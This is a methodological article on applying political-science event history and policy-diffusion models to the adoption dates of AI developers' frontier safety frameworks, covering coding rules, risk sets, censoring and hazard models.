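# Using adoption dates to test who caused AI safety practices: event-history and policy-diffusion models

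## What adoption dates can show

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and how it will respond to the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. By November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced one, more than half of them during that year.

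Political scientists have long studied how practices spread among governments. One American state sets up a lottery or passes a welfare law, others do the same over the following years, and researchers ask why each acted when it did. Their main tool, event history analysis, uses the date each government acted to estimate what raised or lowered its chance of acting in a given year. AI safety practices have adoption dates too, including safety frameworks, system cards (the reports that developers release alongside a model), and red-team programs, in which people or tools attack a system to find its failures. In principle, the same tool can therefore test claims about who started each trend.

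Anthropic, the first mover, made one such claim when it announced version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the original had encouraged others, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise these documents, dates Anthropic's framework to 19 September 2023, OpenAI's to 18 December 2023 and Google DeepMind's to 17 May 2024. OpenAI followed after 90 days, but Google DeepMind took almost eight months, which is longer than "a few months" suggests.

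The order of the dates rules out some explanations. For example, OpenAI's publication in December cannot have prompted Anthropic's in September. Many other explanations remain possible. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, says that METR introduced the concept in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, traces the first frameworks to late 2023 and lists Anthropic, OpenAI and METR together. The three dates would be the same if Anthropic had led, if both rivals had taken the idea from METR, or if all three companies were reacting to the same events of that year.

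### The counterfactual question

A claim that Anthropic's move caused OpenAI's is partly a claim about what OpenAI would have done if Anthropic had published nothing in September 2023. OpenAI might have published on the same December day, some months later, or never. Anthropic deserves no credit in the first case, credit for speeding up publication in the second, and full credit in the third. The recorded date is 18 December 2023 in all three cases, so the date alone can't distinguish them.

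A single company's adoption date cannot settle whether the leader caused it to publish a framework. But with data on several companies, a researcher can ask how likely a company without a framework was to publish one in a given quarter, and whether that chance rose after the leader published its own.

In a hypothetical example, a company without a framework has a 10% chance of publishing one in any quarter if the leader does nothing, and a 30% chance in any quarter after the leader publishes. After two quarters, 19% of companies would have a framework if the leader had done nothing, and 51% if it had published. If the leader's move put nobody off, about 63% of the companies that followed within six months (32 of every 51) would not have published by then on their own. The other 37% would have, but the dates don't show which companies are in which group. So even if the leader's influence is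 real and large, the dates can give only a probability that any one follower published because of it.

The same numbers also show why timing matters more than a final count. After five years, 88% of companies would have a framework without the leader and 99.9% with it. A count of adopters at that point would show little of the leader's effect, even if the leader had tripled the pace, because nearly all of that effect would be on how soon companies adopted rather than whether they ever did.

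### Hazard, risk set and censoring

The 10% and 30% in that example are hazards. A hazard is the chance that an organisation that has not yet adopted will do so in a given period. The organisations that have not yet adopted are the risk set for that period. Adoption here means a dated event defined by a stated rule, such as the first publication of a framework. The simplest estimate of the hazard is the number of adoptions in a period divided by the size of the risk set at its start.

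Take six invented firms and follow them for four half-years.

| Half-year | Firms in the risk set | Adoptions | Hazard | Share not yet adopting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.33 |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the chances of not adopting in each half-year so far: 5/6 after the first, 5/6 × 1 after the second, and 5/6 × 1 × 3/5 after the third. Between the third and fourth half-years the number of adoptions halves, but the hazard falls only from 0.40 to 0.33 because fewer firms had yet to adopt. Someone who counted only new frameworks would conclude that interest had dropped sharply.

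Two of the six firms do not adopt during the four half-years observed. Their adoption times are censored, because they may adopt later or never. They still belong in the denominator of every hazard, since each went all four periods without adopting. If a researcher drops them, the hazards become 1/4, 0, 2/3 and 1, and every firm appears to have adopted. The opposite problem, left-censoring, arises when some organisations adopted before the record begins. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, note that researchers usually avoid it by starting with the first adoption.

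It is easy to make the mistake of dropping the hold-outs when studying real frameworks. Zhu's corpus covers the twelve developers that have published one, which suits a study of revisions. But using those twelve as the risk set gives half-yearly hazards of 2/12, 2/10, 1/8 and 7/7 from late 2023. The final figure, a certainty of adopting in early 2025, is an artefact of leaving every company that could have published a framework and did not out of the denominator.

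To claim credit is to assert diffusion, meaning that one organisation's adoption changes the hazard of adoption for others. Connor and Clauset (2018), in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, give the usual definition for governments, a process in which one government's decisions depend on policies already in force elsewhere. They also describe the typical S-shaped curve, in which a few states adopt first, many follow, and the last ones adopt slowly. The curve is weak evidence of diffusion, because organisations that never looked at one another would also produce it if their own reasons for acting became pressing at dates clustered around a common middle. Similar documents raise the same difficulty. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), on the public lists in which governments record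 their AI systems, points out that similarity may reflect shared administrative problems, and calls for evidence of actual links between adopters before anyone names a mechanism.

### From state programmes to event history analysis

The method grew out of work on the American states. Walker (1969), in *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, asked why some states adopt new programmes sooner than others. He studied the decision to start a programme, while others had studied how much states spent. He used adoption dates for 88 programmes to score states for innovativeness. The archived version of his data, Walker (1992), *Diffusion of Public Policy Innovation Among the American States*, records the year each of 48 states began each of 85 programmes, and is a fair model for a dated record of AI safety practices.

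Gray (1973) studied laws on civil rights, welfare and education. She assumed that officials from states with a law mix freely with officials from states without one, so that each remaining state's chance of adopting rises with the number that already have. If A of N states have adopted, new adoptions are proportional to A × (N − A), so cumulative adoptions follow the S-shaped curve. She also doubted that one score could compare states across policies and decades. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) credit that criticism with moving the field from studying general innovativeness to studying single policies, a shift that event history analysis sped up.

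By the 1980s, some researchers explained a state's adoption of a policy by its own politics, wealth and population, and others by what nearby states had done. Berry and Berry (1990) argued in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* that neither explanation could be right alone and that the usual tests were poor. Researchers studying influence inferred it when neighbouring states adopted in close succession, but neighbours are often alike and may adopt for their own reasons. Researchers studying internal causes might explain a recent adoption with decades-old facts about the state. Surveys of officials could in theory identify real influence, but by the time they were conducted, many of the decision-makers had left, and memories were unreliable.

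Their answer was to put both kinds of cause into one model of the hazard. Each state contributes one row of data for every year in which it could still adopt a lottery. New Hampshire, the first to adopt, contributes a single row for 1964; a state that held out contributes a row for every year to 1986. The model for state *i* in year *t* is:

Chance of adopting, given no lottery yet = Φ(b₀ + b₁ fiscal health + b₂ one-party control + b₃ election year + b₄ mid-cycle year + b₅ income + b₆ fundamentalist share of the population + b₇ number of neighbours with a lottery)

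Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The data covered 48 states and 27 adoptions, so only about 3% of the roughly 900 state-years included an adoption. The coefficient on the neighbour term was clearly positive even with the internal causes in the model. For an otherwise average state in an election year, the predicted chance of adopting was 1.3% if no neighbouring state had a lottery, 4.2% if two did and 11.0% if four did.

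Berry and Berry also concluded that neighbours matter more when a state has its own reasons to act. In the year after an election, when politicians gain least from a popular measure, four neighbours raised the predicted chance only from 0.1% to 2.2%. The conclusion holds if the effect is measured in percentage points, but as a ratio the effect is larger after an election. Since the equation has no interaction term, the pattern comes from the shape of Φ.

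Berry and Berry reasoned that if neighbouring states merely resembled one another, the coefficient on the neighbour term would fall towards zero once the model included the resemblance. This holds for the resemblances they measured. An unmeasured one, such as a lottery company lobbying a whole region at once, would still affect the coefficient and could be mistaken for influence between states. A positive coefficient also does not identify the kind of influence. Officials may have learned from neighbouring states, or they may have wanted to stop residents crossing the border to buy tickets.

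### How AI developers differ from the states

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an event history model of AI developers' safety practices. Mallinson and Jansa cite diffusion studies of AI laws in American states, but these concern legislatures. Research on developers' safety frameworks mostly examines their text. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria at a single point in time. Zhu comes closest to an event history, with a date for every public version, but uses the versions to find changes that developers did not announce.

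Part of the reason may be that the case suits the method badly. Twelve adoptions is a small number even by the standards of research on state policies. Mallinson and Jansa took 83 policies that at least 42 states had adopted and re-estimated the same model each time they added another year's adopters. The estimated effect of neighbours swung widely, sometimes changing sign, until about 20 states had adopted, and for some policies its statistical significance stayed erratic long after that. For lotteries, which 44 states had by 2013, the neighbour effect shrank but was still present. For some other policies, a researcher who had stopped at the twelfth adopter might have published the opposite of what the full record supports.

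The period is also short. Lotteries took 22 years to reach 27 states, whereas the twelve frameworks in Zhu's corpus appeared within seventeen months. Calendar years would give only three periods, so a model needs quarters or months. Much of what might explain adoption, such as a company's revenue or its standing with regulators, is hard to measure that often for private firms. Because the decisions are recent, though, many of the people who made them could still answer questions, which is an advantage over the state studies.

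Berry and Berry could separate the influence of neighbouring states from whatever was happening nationally in the same year because some states bordered more lottery states than others. In 1970, for example, Vermont bordered two and California none. By contrast, when Anthropic published its policy on the web in September 2023, every rival could read it the same day. Unless the policy influenced some companies more than others, adoption dates can't distinguish its effect from that of anything else that happened that month.

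Developers also attend the same summits. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counted four published frameworks and a further 13 companies that had promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish one by the Paris summit of February 2025. Seven of the twelve frameworks in Zhu's corpus date from 3 to 17 February 2025. A shared deadline could produce that cluster even if no company looked at what the others were doing.

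The choice of start date causes a subtler problem. Berry and Berry treated no state as at risk before the first adoption, which makes sense when the question is what moved the later states. For frameworks, however, the first adopter, Anthropic, is also the company whose influence is in dispute. If the data start on 19 September 2023, they include no period in which OpenAI could have adopted and Anthropic had not, so hazards before and after Anthropic's adoption can't be compared. Starting earlier in 2023, when METR says it introduced the concept, adds a few months with no adoptions, too few to show what rivals would have done without Anthropic's example. The comparison has to rely on differences in how much reason each company had to care what Anthropic did.

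## Building the record of adoption dates

Political scientists who study state laws can usually look up the day a legislature acted, and the list of states hardly changes. Adoption by AI developers is harder to record because they publish betas, drafts and statements of intent, and there is no official list of the companies that could have published a safety framework. A researcher therefore needs to write rules before collecting any dates, because someone who chooses the rules after seeing the dates can often get the answer they hoped for. The rules have to settle what counts as the practice, which date to use, which organisations belong in the risk set, when each one enters it, and when observation ends.

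### What counts as a framework

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, define a framework by four components: how the company looks for ways its systems could cause a catastrophe, how it tests what those systems can do, what protections it will add at each level of capability, and how it will make sure it follows the policy. They name four companies as adopters in 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models.

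METR worked from examples instead. In August 2024 METR compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and drew out what they shared. It later checked all twelve published frameworks for nine shared elements. These are the results in the December 2025 edition from METR:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Oversight and accountability | 12 | none |
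| Plan for updating the policy | 12 | none |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

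Under a strict rule for what counts as adoption, the best single test is whether a company's document sets capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, at which the developer promises stronger protections. Unlike a general statement about responsible AI, it ties a test result to a response. The companies that fail this test also wrote rather different documents. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, mostly as risks to its business customers, and explicitly leaves out nuclear risks and self-replicating models. It is debatable whether Cohere adopted the same practice as Anthropic, and so is any claim that Anthropic started a trend that Cohere joined.

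However, METR's checklist is a flawed test of influence because METR built it from the three earliest large policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a later company scores well by resembling them. If a researcher counts only high scorers as adopters, every adopter will look like a follower of those three companies, and a company that managed the same risks in a very different way would not appear in the record. Alaga and colleagues' four components are less exposed to this problem, since they also appear in general risk-management standards that predate the frameworks.

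Coders also change their minds. METR applied the checklist to the same twelve companies in March 2025, and 7 of the 108 answers (nine for each company) differ from those of December. Three of the changes concern xAI, which had replaced its document in between. The other four concern Meta, Cohere and NVIDIA, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists no updates to their frameworks, so METR presumably read the same text differently the second time. The number of companies with all nine elements rose from five in March to six in December, when Meta was added. Two people should therefore code each document separately and report how often they disagreed. Ideally, neither should have a stake in the companies. SaferAI, whose researchers scored the twelve frameworks, disclosed that it had helped write G42's.

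IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. Both published documents after signing the Seoul commitments, and in March 2025 METR described these documents as similar to the frameworks. METR later listed them separately because IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

A reasonable main rule is to count a developer as an adopter once it publishes a dedicated document setting out how it will evaluate its models for severe risks and respond to the results. Following METR's judgement, this gives twelve adopters, while IBM and Samsung have not yet adopted. A stricter rule would also require capability thresholds, and a looser one would count any published statement of how a company manages the risks of more capable models.

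### Which date counts

A framework can have at least four dates: when the company promised it, when it released a draft, when it published the document, and when the document took effect. The promise date is the easiest to rule out as the adoption date. The UK government announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had signed commitments at the Seoul summit. If a promise counted as adoption, every signatory that still lacked a framework would have adopted on the same day, and the dates would not show which of them moved sooner.

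OpenAI is a harder case because it described its policy publicly before publishing it. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a plan for a new team to write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". In an update for the UK AI Safety Summit dated 26 October 2023, OpenAI (2023) also wrote that it was "developing a Preparedness Framework". Both texts list the risks that OpenAI planned to track, including cyberattacks, persuasion and biological threats, but neither contains a threshold or a rule for stopping.

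Both appeared 53 days later in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December. It defines four risk levels, from low to critical, in each category. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk was medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or below. The adoption date is 18 December because the October texts were promises.

OpenAI's December 2023 framework was a beta. A commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote at the time, in *OpenAI preparedness framework*, that it was a responsible scaling policy under another name and was "not done". If betas don't count, OpenAI's adoption date moves sixteen months later, to 15 April 2025, when it released version 2. But there are good reasons to count the beta: METR was working from it in March 2025 when it found all nine elements in OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI's *An Update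 on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates the framework's publication to December 2023.

xAI's draft is less straightforward, because the company changed the part that matters. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that the final version of August 2025 removed them. METR, however, still credits the final version with thresholds, and quotes a passage in which xAI says it outlines thresholds that it "may utilize". Under the strict rule, then, xAI adopted in February 2025 if drafts count. If drafts do not count, it adopted in August on METR's reading and has never adopted on SaferAI's. The simplest course is to count the draft under both rules and record the removal as a separate event, since withdrawing a commitment is a different matter from never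 having made one.

The last of the four dates, entry into force, seems closest to how researchers date laws. It rarely helps here because many companies do not state one. Anthropic did, but the date adds nothing because the first version of its policy took effect on 19 September 2023, the day Anthropic (2023) announced it with its board's approval.

Existing datasets can still get adoption dates wrong. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, gives each document a "proposed" date and an "enacted" date, a distinction that suits legislation. It lists the policy of Anthropic (2024) as proposed on 19 September 2023 and enacted on 15 October 2024, when Anthropic released version 2.0. For the beta of OpenAI (2023), it gives 18 December 2023 as both dates. A researcher who used the "enacted" column would find that OpenAI adopted its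 policy first and Anthropic followed 302 days later. AGORA also lists OpenAI's October update as enacted on the day it appeared, although the policy it described was unfinished.

The publication date is best for the main rule because outsiders can check it and a rival can only respond to a document it knows about. But it misses internal practice. In the October update, OpenAI described a joint safety board with Microsoft that had to approve the release of models above a certain capability. The board first reviewed GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and OpenAI noted that the board had some features of a responsible scaling policy. If unpublished arrangements counted, OpenAI and Microsoft might both have earlier adoption dates than Anthropic. But outsiders know of this board only because OpenAI chose to mention it, and other companies may have had arrangements they never mentioned.

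Web pages also change after publication. OpenAI's October 2023 announcement launched a competition but now includes the winners, so the text must have been edited since. The announcement and the summit update also use different names for the planned policy, possibly because OpenAI later revised the update. Researchers should save a copy of each document when they code it and look for archived versions of older ones.

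### The dates

The table follows the main rule. The last column shows how many of METR's nine elements each framework contained as of December 2025. An asterisk marks frameworks without capability thresholds.

| Developer | Document | First published | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 9 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 18 December 2023 | 9 |
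| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 9 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | mid-2024, month disputed | 5* |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | 7 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | 9 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | about 6 February 2025 | 9 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 | 9 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | 8 |
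| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | 4* |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | February 2025 | 6 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February 2025 | 5* |

The dates vary in quality. Those for Anthropic and OpenAI come from the companies' own documents, and Google DeepMind's comes from Zhu's study of revisions. The days for Meta and Microsoft come from a 20 March 2026 copy of METR's list, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. Alaga and colleagues give the month for Magic. For most of the others, Zhu's record puts the date between 3 and 17 February 2025, and the names of files METR linked to in March 2025 sometimes narrow it down. Amazon's file name contains "2-7" and "2-9", which look like dates of late drafts. The web address of G42's file appears to contain a server's time stamp, which decodes to the morning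 of 6 February.

These clues can also conflict. METR linked to a copy of xAI's draft with 20 February in its name, three days after the last February date in Zhu's record. Either xAI had posted an earlier copy or one of the dates is wrong. Naver's date matters more. Zhu's record has two adoptions in the first half of 2024 and one in the second. Google DeepMind published in May and Magic in July, so Naver must belong to the first half in that record. But METR's list, which seems to run in order of publication, places Naver after Magic. One source may have used a Korean original and the other an English translation. Until someone settles the date, the researcher should run the analysis with Naver in each position.

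Most models of this case will measure time in months or quarters, so the missing days for Amazon, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA matter little. Exact days would matter for a question about order within February 2025, such as whether Microsoft published its framework because Meta had done so five days earlier. Companies are unlikely to have influenced each other within that month, because five days is very little time to write and approve a framework.

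Newer documents from companies already in the table do not change these dates. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. All five were already adopters. Some of the new texts are separate legal documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers models that fall under California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. For the question of who started the voluntary practice, these documents count as revisions. A study of compliance with the two laws would treat them as first adoptions of a different practice, and would need a new starting date for measuring time to adoption.

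### Who could have adopted

The twelve adopters can't serve as the risk set, so the obvious alternative is the companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Each of them promised to publish a framework, and the list is public. METR reports that four companies joined the original sixteen, making twenty. Twelve have frameworks. By METR's count, six had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. The remaining two are IBM and Samsung, and all eight enter the main record as censored.

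Stelling and colleagues list the twelve adopters and the six companies that had not kept their promise. The other two of the twenty signatories, IBM and Samsung, had come close to adopting, and a risk set built from only those two lists would leave them out.

The signatories are a convenient but biased risk set, because companies that promise to publish a framework are more likely to publish one than companies that refuse. Stelling and colleagues name Alibaba and DeepSeek as developers that have neither signed nor published. Leaving them out raises the estimated hazard and removes the best evidence of what happens without such a commitment.

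The list also depends on hindsight. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published before the summit, Google DeepMind by only four days, so the list can't have defined who was at risk of adopting in 2023. Magic is a clearer example, because it published its policy in July 2024 but was not among the original sixteen signatories. The page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additional signatories only on 7 February 2025. If companies join the list partly because they already have a framework, it will contain too many adopters.

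A better risk set would select companies by a rule unrelated to frameworks or promises, such as having released a general-purpose model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power. Alibaba and DeepSeek might well qualify, and some signatories might not. Applying this rule would take a good deal of guesswork, because many companies do not disclose how they trained their models. A practical compromise is to run the main analysis on the twenty signatories and then repeat it with the known non-signatories added.

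### When each clock starts and stops

A company should enter the risk set on the date it could first have adopted, which varies by company. Safe Superintelligence, founded in June 2024, could not have published anything in 2023. Giving it rows for that year would count it as a non-adopter before it existed and make the early hazard too low. The usual solution is delayed entry, in which a company contributes no rows until it meets the rule for the risk set. Any researcher who adds newer companies to the twenty signatories will need delayed entry.

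Companies can leave the risk set too. Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff in March 2024, two months before Inflection signed at Seoul. If Inflection no longer trains frontier models, counting it as a hold-out in every later period overstates how many companies are resisting. The researcher should set an exit date by the same rule that decided entry and treat the company as censored from then on.

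The record's start date is also debatable. METR, then called ARC Evals, wrote in *Responsible scaling practices* that it had been "consulting with several parties" on such policies. Anthropic's announcement also credits ARC Evals with originating the broader framework that inspired its approach. A company involved in those talks could have published before September 2023, while one outside them would probably have had to come up with the idea itself. If the participants can be identified, their clocks should start with the consultations. Otherwise the simplest choice is to start every existing company's clock on the same day in 2023 and check whether moving that day by a few months changes the results.

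Observation ends on the last day someone checked, which may be well before the day of the analysis. METR's count from December 2025 covers all eight hold-outs. Stelling and colleagues updated the text of their paper after Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, and the paper still names the same six companies. But their assessment period had closed by then, and they may not have searched again for each company. December 2025 is therefore a safe censoring date for all eight. Using October 2026 instead would claim ten months of observation that nobody had made. To extend the record, a researcher has to search each company's site and write down the date of the search, even when the search finds nothing.

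New law makes the absence of a published framework harder to interpret. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give a framework to the EU AI Office, whereas California requires large developers to publish theirs. A company could have given the AI Office a framework without publishing it. The main rule would still count that company as a hold-out, so from 2026 onwards censoring means only that a company had not published a framework.

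### How much the rules matter

The loose rule gives very different early dates. Before its 2023 summit, the UK government asked leading companies to outline their safety policies in nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling", or how they would manage risk as their models became more capable. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) dates the replies to 27 October 2023. Its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six participants: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. If such statements count as adoption, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon adopted more than fifteen months before they published frameworks.

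| Rule | Adopters by December 2025 | Second adopter | Days after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: any published statement on managing the risks of more capable models | 14 | OpenAI, 26 October 2023 | 37 |
| Main: dedicated framework, drafts included | 12 | OpenAI, 18 December 2023 | 90 |
| Strict: main rule plus capability thresholds | 9 | OpenAI, 18 December 2023 | 90 |
| Main rule plus all nine of METR's elements | 6 | OpenAI, 18 December 2023 | 90 |
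| Main rule, finished versions only | 12 | Google DeepMind, 17 May 2024 | 241 |
| Strict rule, finished versions only, with SaferAI's reading of xAI | 8 | Google DeepMind, 17 May 2024 | 241 |

Requiring more content cuts the number of adopters from twelve to six but leaves the gap between the first two at 90 days, because OpenAI's beta already had every required element. If betas and drafts are excluded instead, there are still twelve adopters, but the gap widens to 241 days. OpenAI then adopted 574 days after Anthropic, and Anthropic's claim that its rivals followed within a few months would be wrong about both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The claim looks strongest under the loose rule, where OpenAI took 37 days and Google DeepMind 38. But the companies were then answering a request from the British government, which weakens the claim that they were following Anthropic.

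The rules also change the hazards. These hazards use all twenty signatories as the risk set and place Naver in the first half of 2024, as Zhu's record does. The loose column assumes that IBM and Samsung published in early 2025, as most of the other signatories did.

| Half-year | Loose rule | Main rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 6/20 = 0.30 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| Early 2024 | 1/14 = 0.07 | 2/18 = 0.11 | 1/18 = 0.06 |
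| Late 2024 | 1/13 = 0.08 | 1/16 = 0.06 | 1/17 = 0.06 |
| Early 2025 | 6/12 = 0.50 | 7/15 = 0.47 | 5/16 = 0.31 |
| Late 2025 | 0/6 = 0 | 0/8 = 0 | 0/11 = 0 |

Under the main rule, the hazard stayed near 10% per half-year until early 2025, then rose to nearly 50%. Under the loose rule, adoptions came in two bursts, just before the British summit of 2023 and around the Paris summit of February 2025. Only two companies adopted in between, although the Seoul summit fell in that period. All three columns show the jump in early 2025, so conclusions based on it depend fairly little on the coding rule. Conclusions about late 2023, when Anthropic's example was new and its influence on rivals should have been easiest to see, depend heavily on whether a reply to the British government counts as a framework.

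Whether a published claim about adoption holds can depend on the counting rule. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, wrote that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025. This is true under the main rule, which gives a rise from five to twelve, and under the strict rule, which gives a rise from four to nine. It is not true if all nine elements are required, because the number then exactly doubled, from three to six, or under the loose rule, where it less than doubled, from eight to fourteen.

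## Fitting a hazard model to a few organisations

The half-yearly hazards in the last table treat all companies alike. In early 2025, 47% of the signatories without a framework published one, but that group included both companies that compete with Anthropic for every large customer and companies that rarely compete with it. A hazard model lets the chance of adopting vary with such differences and estimates how much they matter. Researchers who study policy diffusion mostly use two hazard models. The discrete-time logit predicts whether each organisation adopts in each period. The Cox model, which the statistician David Cox introduced in 1972, compares each adopter with the organisations still at risk on the same date. Both work best with far more adoptions than the eleven that followed Anthropic's.

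### A row for every company in every month

The discrete-time model uses the row layout of Berry and Berry's lottery study, with an outcome of 1 in the row where an organisation adopts and 0 in its other rows. For safety frameworks, take the nineteen Seoul signatories other than Anthropic, follow them by month from October 2023 to December 2025, and place Naver's adoption in June 2024. The table then has 365 rows, and eleven of them contain an adoption. The model for company *i* in month *t* is:

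Chance of adopting, given no framework yet = 1 / (1 + e^−(κₜ + βxᵢₜ))

Here xᵢₜ is a characteristic of company i in month t, such as its exposure to the leader, β is the effect of that characteristic, and κₜ is a monthly term that is the same for all companies. A model with several characteristics has a β for each.

The quantity e^β is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the hazard ratio when hazards are high. In the earlier hypothetical example, the leader's move raised the quarterly hazard from 10% to 30%, a hazard ratio of 3. The odds rose from 1/9 to 3/7, an odds ratio of 3.9. If the hazards had been 1% and 3%, the odds ratio would have been 3.06.

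Many researchers used to leave out κₜ. *Beyond Ordinary Logit* (Beck, Katz and Tucker, 1997), published in a journal the next year as *Taking Time Seriously*, explained why this is a mistake. Each row covers one slice of an organisation's waiting time, so a model without a time term assumes that the hazard stays the same however long the organisation has waited. Beck, Katz and Tucker re-analysed a study by Oneal and Russett of 827 pairs of countries between 1951 and 1985, which had found that both trade and democracy made military disputes less likely. When they added terms for the years since a pair's last dispute, the effect of trade shrank to about a fifth and lost statistical significance, while the effect of democracy barely changed. The half-yearly hazard for frameworks went from about 10% to 47% and then to zero, so a model without time terms would be plainly wrong for them.

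The simplest time term is a separate indicator, or dummy variable, for each period. Carter and Signorino (2010), in *Back to the Future*, show how this can fail in small samples with an example of three units that last one, two and three periods, which makes six rows. Only one row belongs to period 3, and it contains an event. The indicator for period 3 therefore predicts the event perfectly, a problem called separation. Its best-fitting coefficient is infinite, and software typically drops both the indicator and the row. In simulations with 2,000 rows and a falling hazard, separation removed about 45% of the indicators on average. Carter and Signorino recommend replacing the indicators with t, t² and t³, where t is the number of periods so far. This needs only three coefficients, and it recovered most of the hazard shapes they tried about as well as more elaborate smoothing methods. They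 also advise rescaling t, for example by dividing it by 100, so that t³ is not far larger than the other variables.

Their advice fits frameworks only in part. Only five of the 27 months contain an adoption, so software would drop 22 monthly indicators and 280 of the 365 rows. This doesn't affect the estimate of β, because a month in which nobody adopts contains no information about which companies adopt sooner. It matters only for describing how the hazard changed over time. A cubic curve would describe that badly too, because the hazard rose from zero in January 2025 to 47% in February and fell back to zero in March, which is too abrupt for a smooth curve to follow. Monthly indicators are the better choice for estimating β, but researchers should not interpret the curve they trace.

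Characteristics that change over time are easy to include because each row can have its own value, but that value should date from before the adoption it is meant to explain. Oneal and Russett used the previous year's trade because a dispute could itself reduce trade in the year it broke out. Similarly, a company might hire policy staff because it is about to publish a framework.

Google DeepMind and Magic both published their frameworks before the UK government listed them as signatories to the Seoul commitments, so a variable for having signed should be 0 for each of them when it adopted. If a researcher coded Magic as a signatory throughout, the model would count Magic's framework towards the effect of signing, even though Magic published it before being listed.

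For companies founded after the record begins, t could count from the start of the record or from each company's founding. Beck and colleagues started t at 1 for newly independent countries, but said analysts would have to make their own judgements. For frameworks, counting from the start of the record is better, because summits and rivals' publications reach every company on the same date, whatever its age.

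### Comparing each adopter with those still at risk

The Cox model treats time as continuous. The hazard of company *i* at time *t* is:

h₀(t) × e^(βxᵢ)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) is common to all companies and can take any shape. If x is 1 for exposed companies and 0 for the others, e^β is the hazard ratio between them.

Whenever a company adopts, the model gives the chance that it was this company rather than another in the risk set:

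e^(βxᵢ) / (sum of e^(βxⱼ) over every company *j* still at risk)

The baseline hazard appears in every term and cancels, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate it. The partial likelihood is the product of these fractions over all the adoptions, and the estimate of β is the value that maximises it. Companies that never adopt have no fraction of their own but remain in the denominators. Anything that is the same for every company on a given date cancels along with the baseline, which is why the leader's move can't enter the model as a simple before-and-after variable. The estimate uses the order of the adoptions but not the lengths of the gaps between them.

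The Cox model therefore suits practices with exact adoption dates that rarely coincide. It suits frameworks poorly, because seven of the eleven followers published in February 2025 and the day is uncertain for several of them. The usual fix for tied dates is Breslow's method, which *The PHREG Procedure*, SAS's manual for a widely used Cox program, describes in full. The method gives every company in the tie the same denominator, as if all fifteen companies had still been at risk when the seventh tied company adopted.

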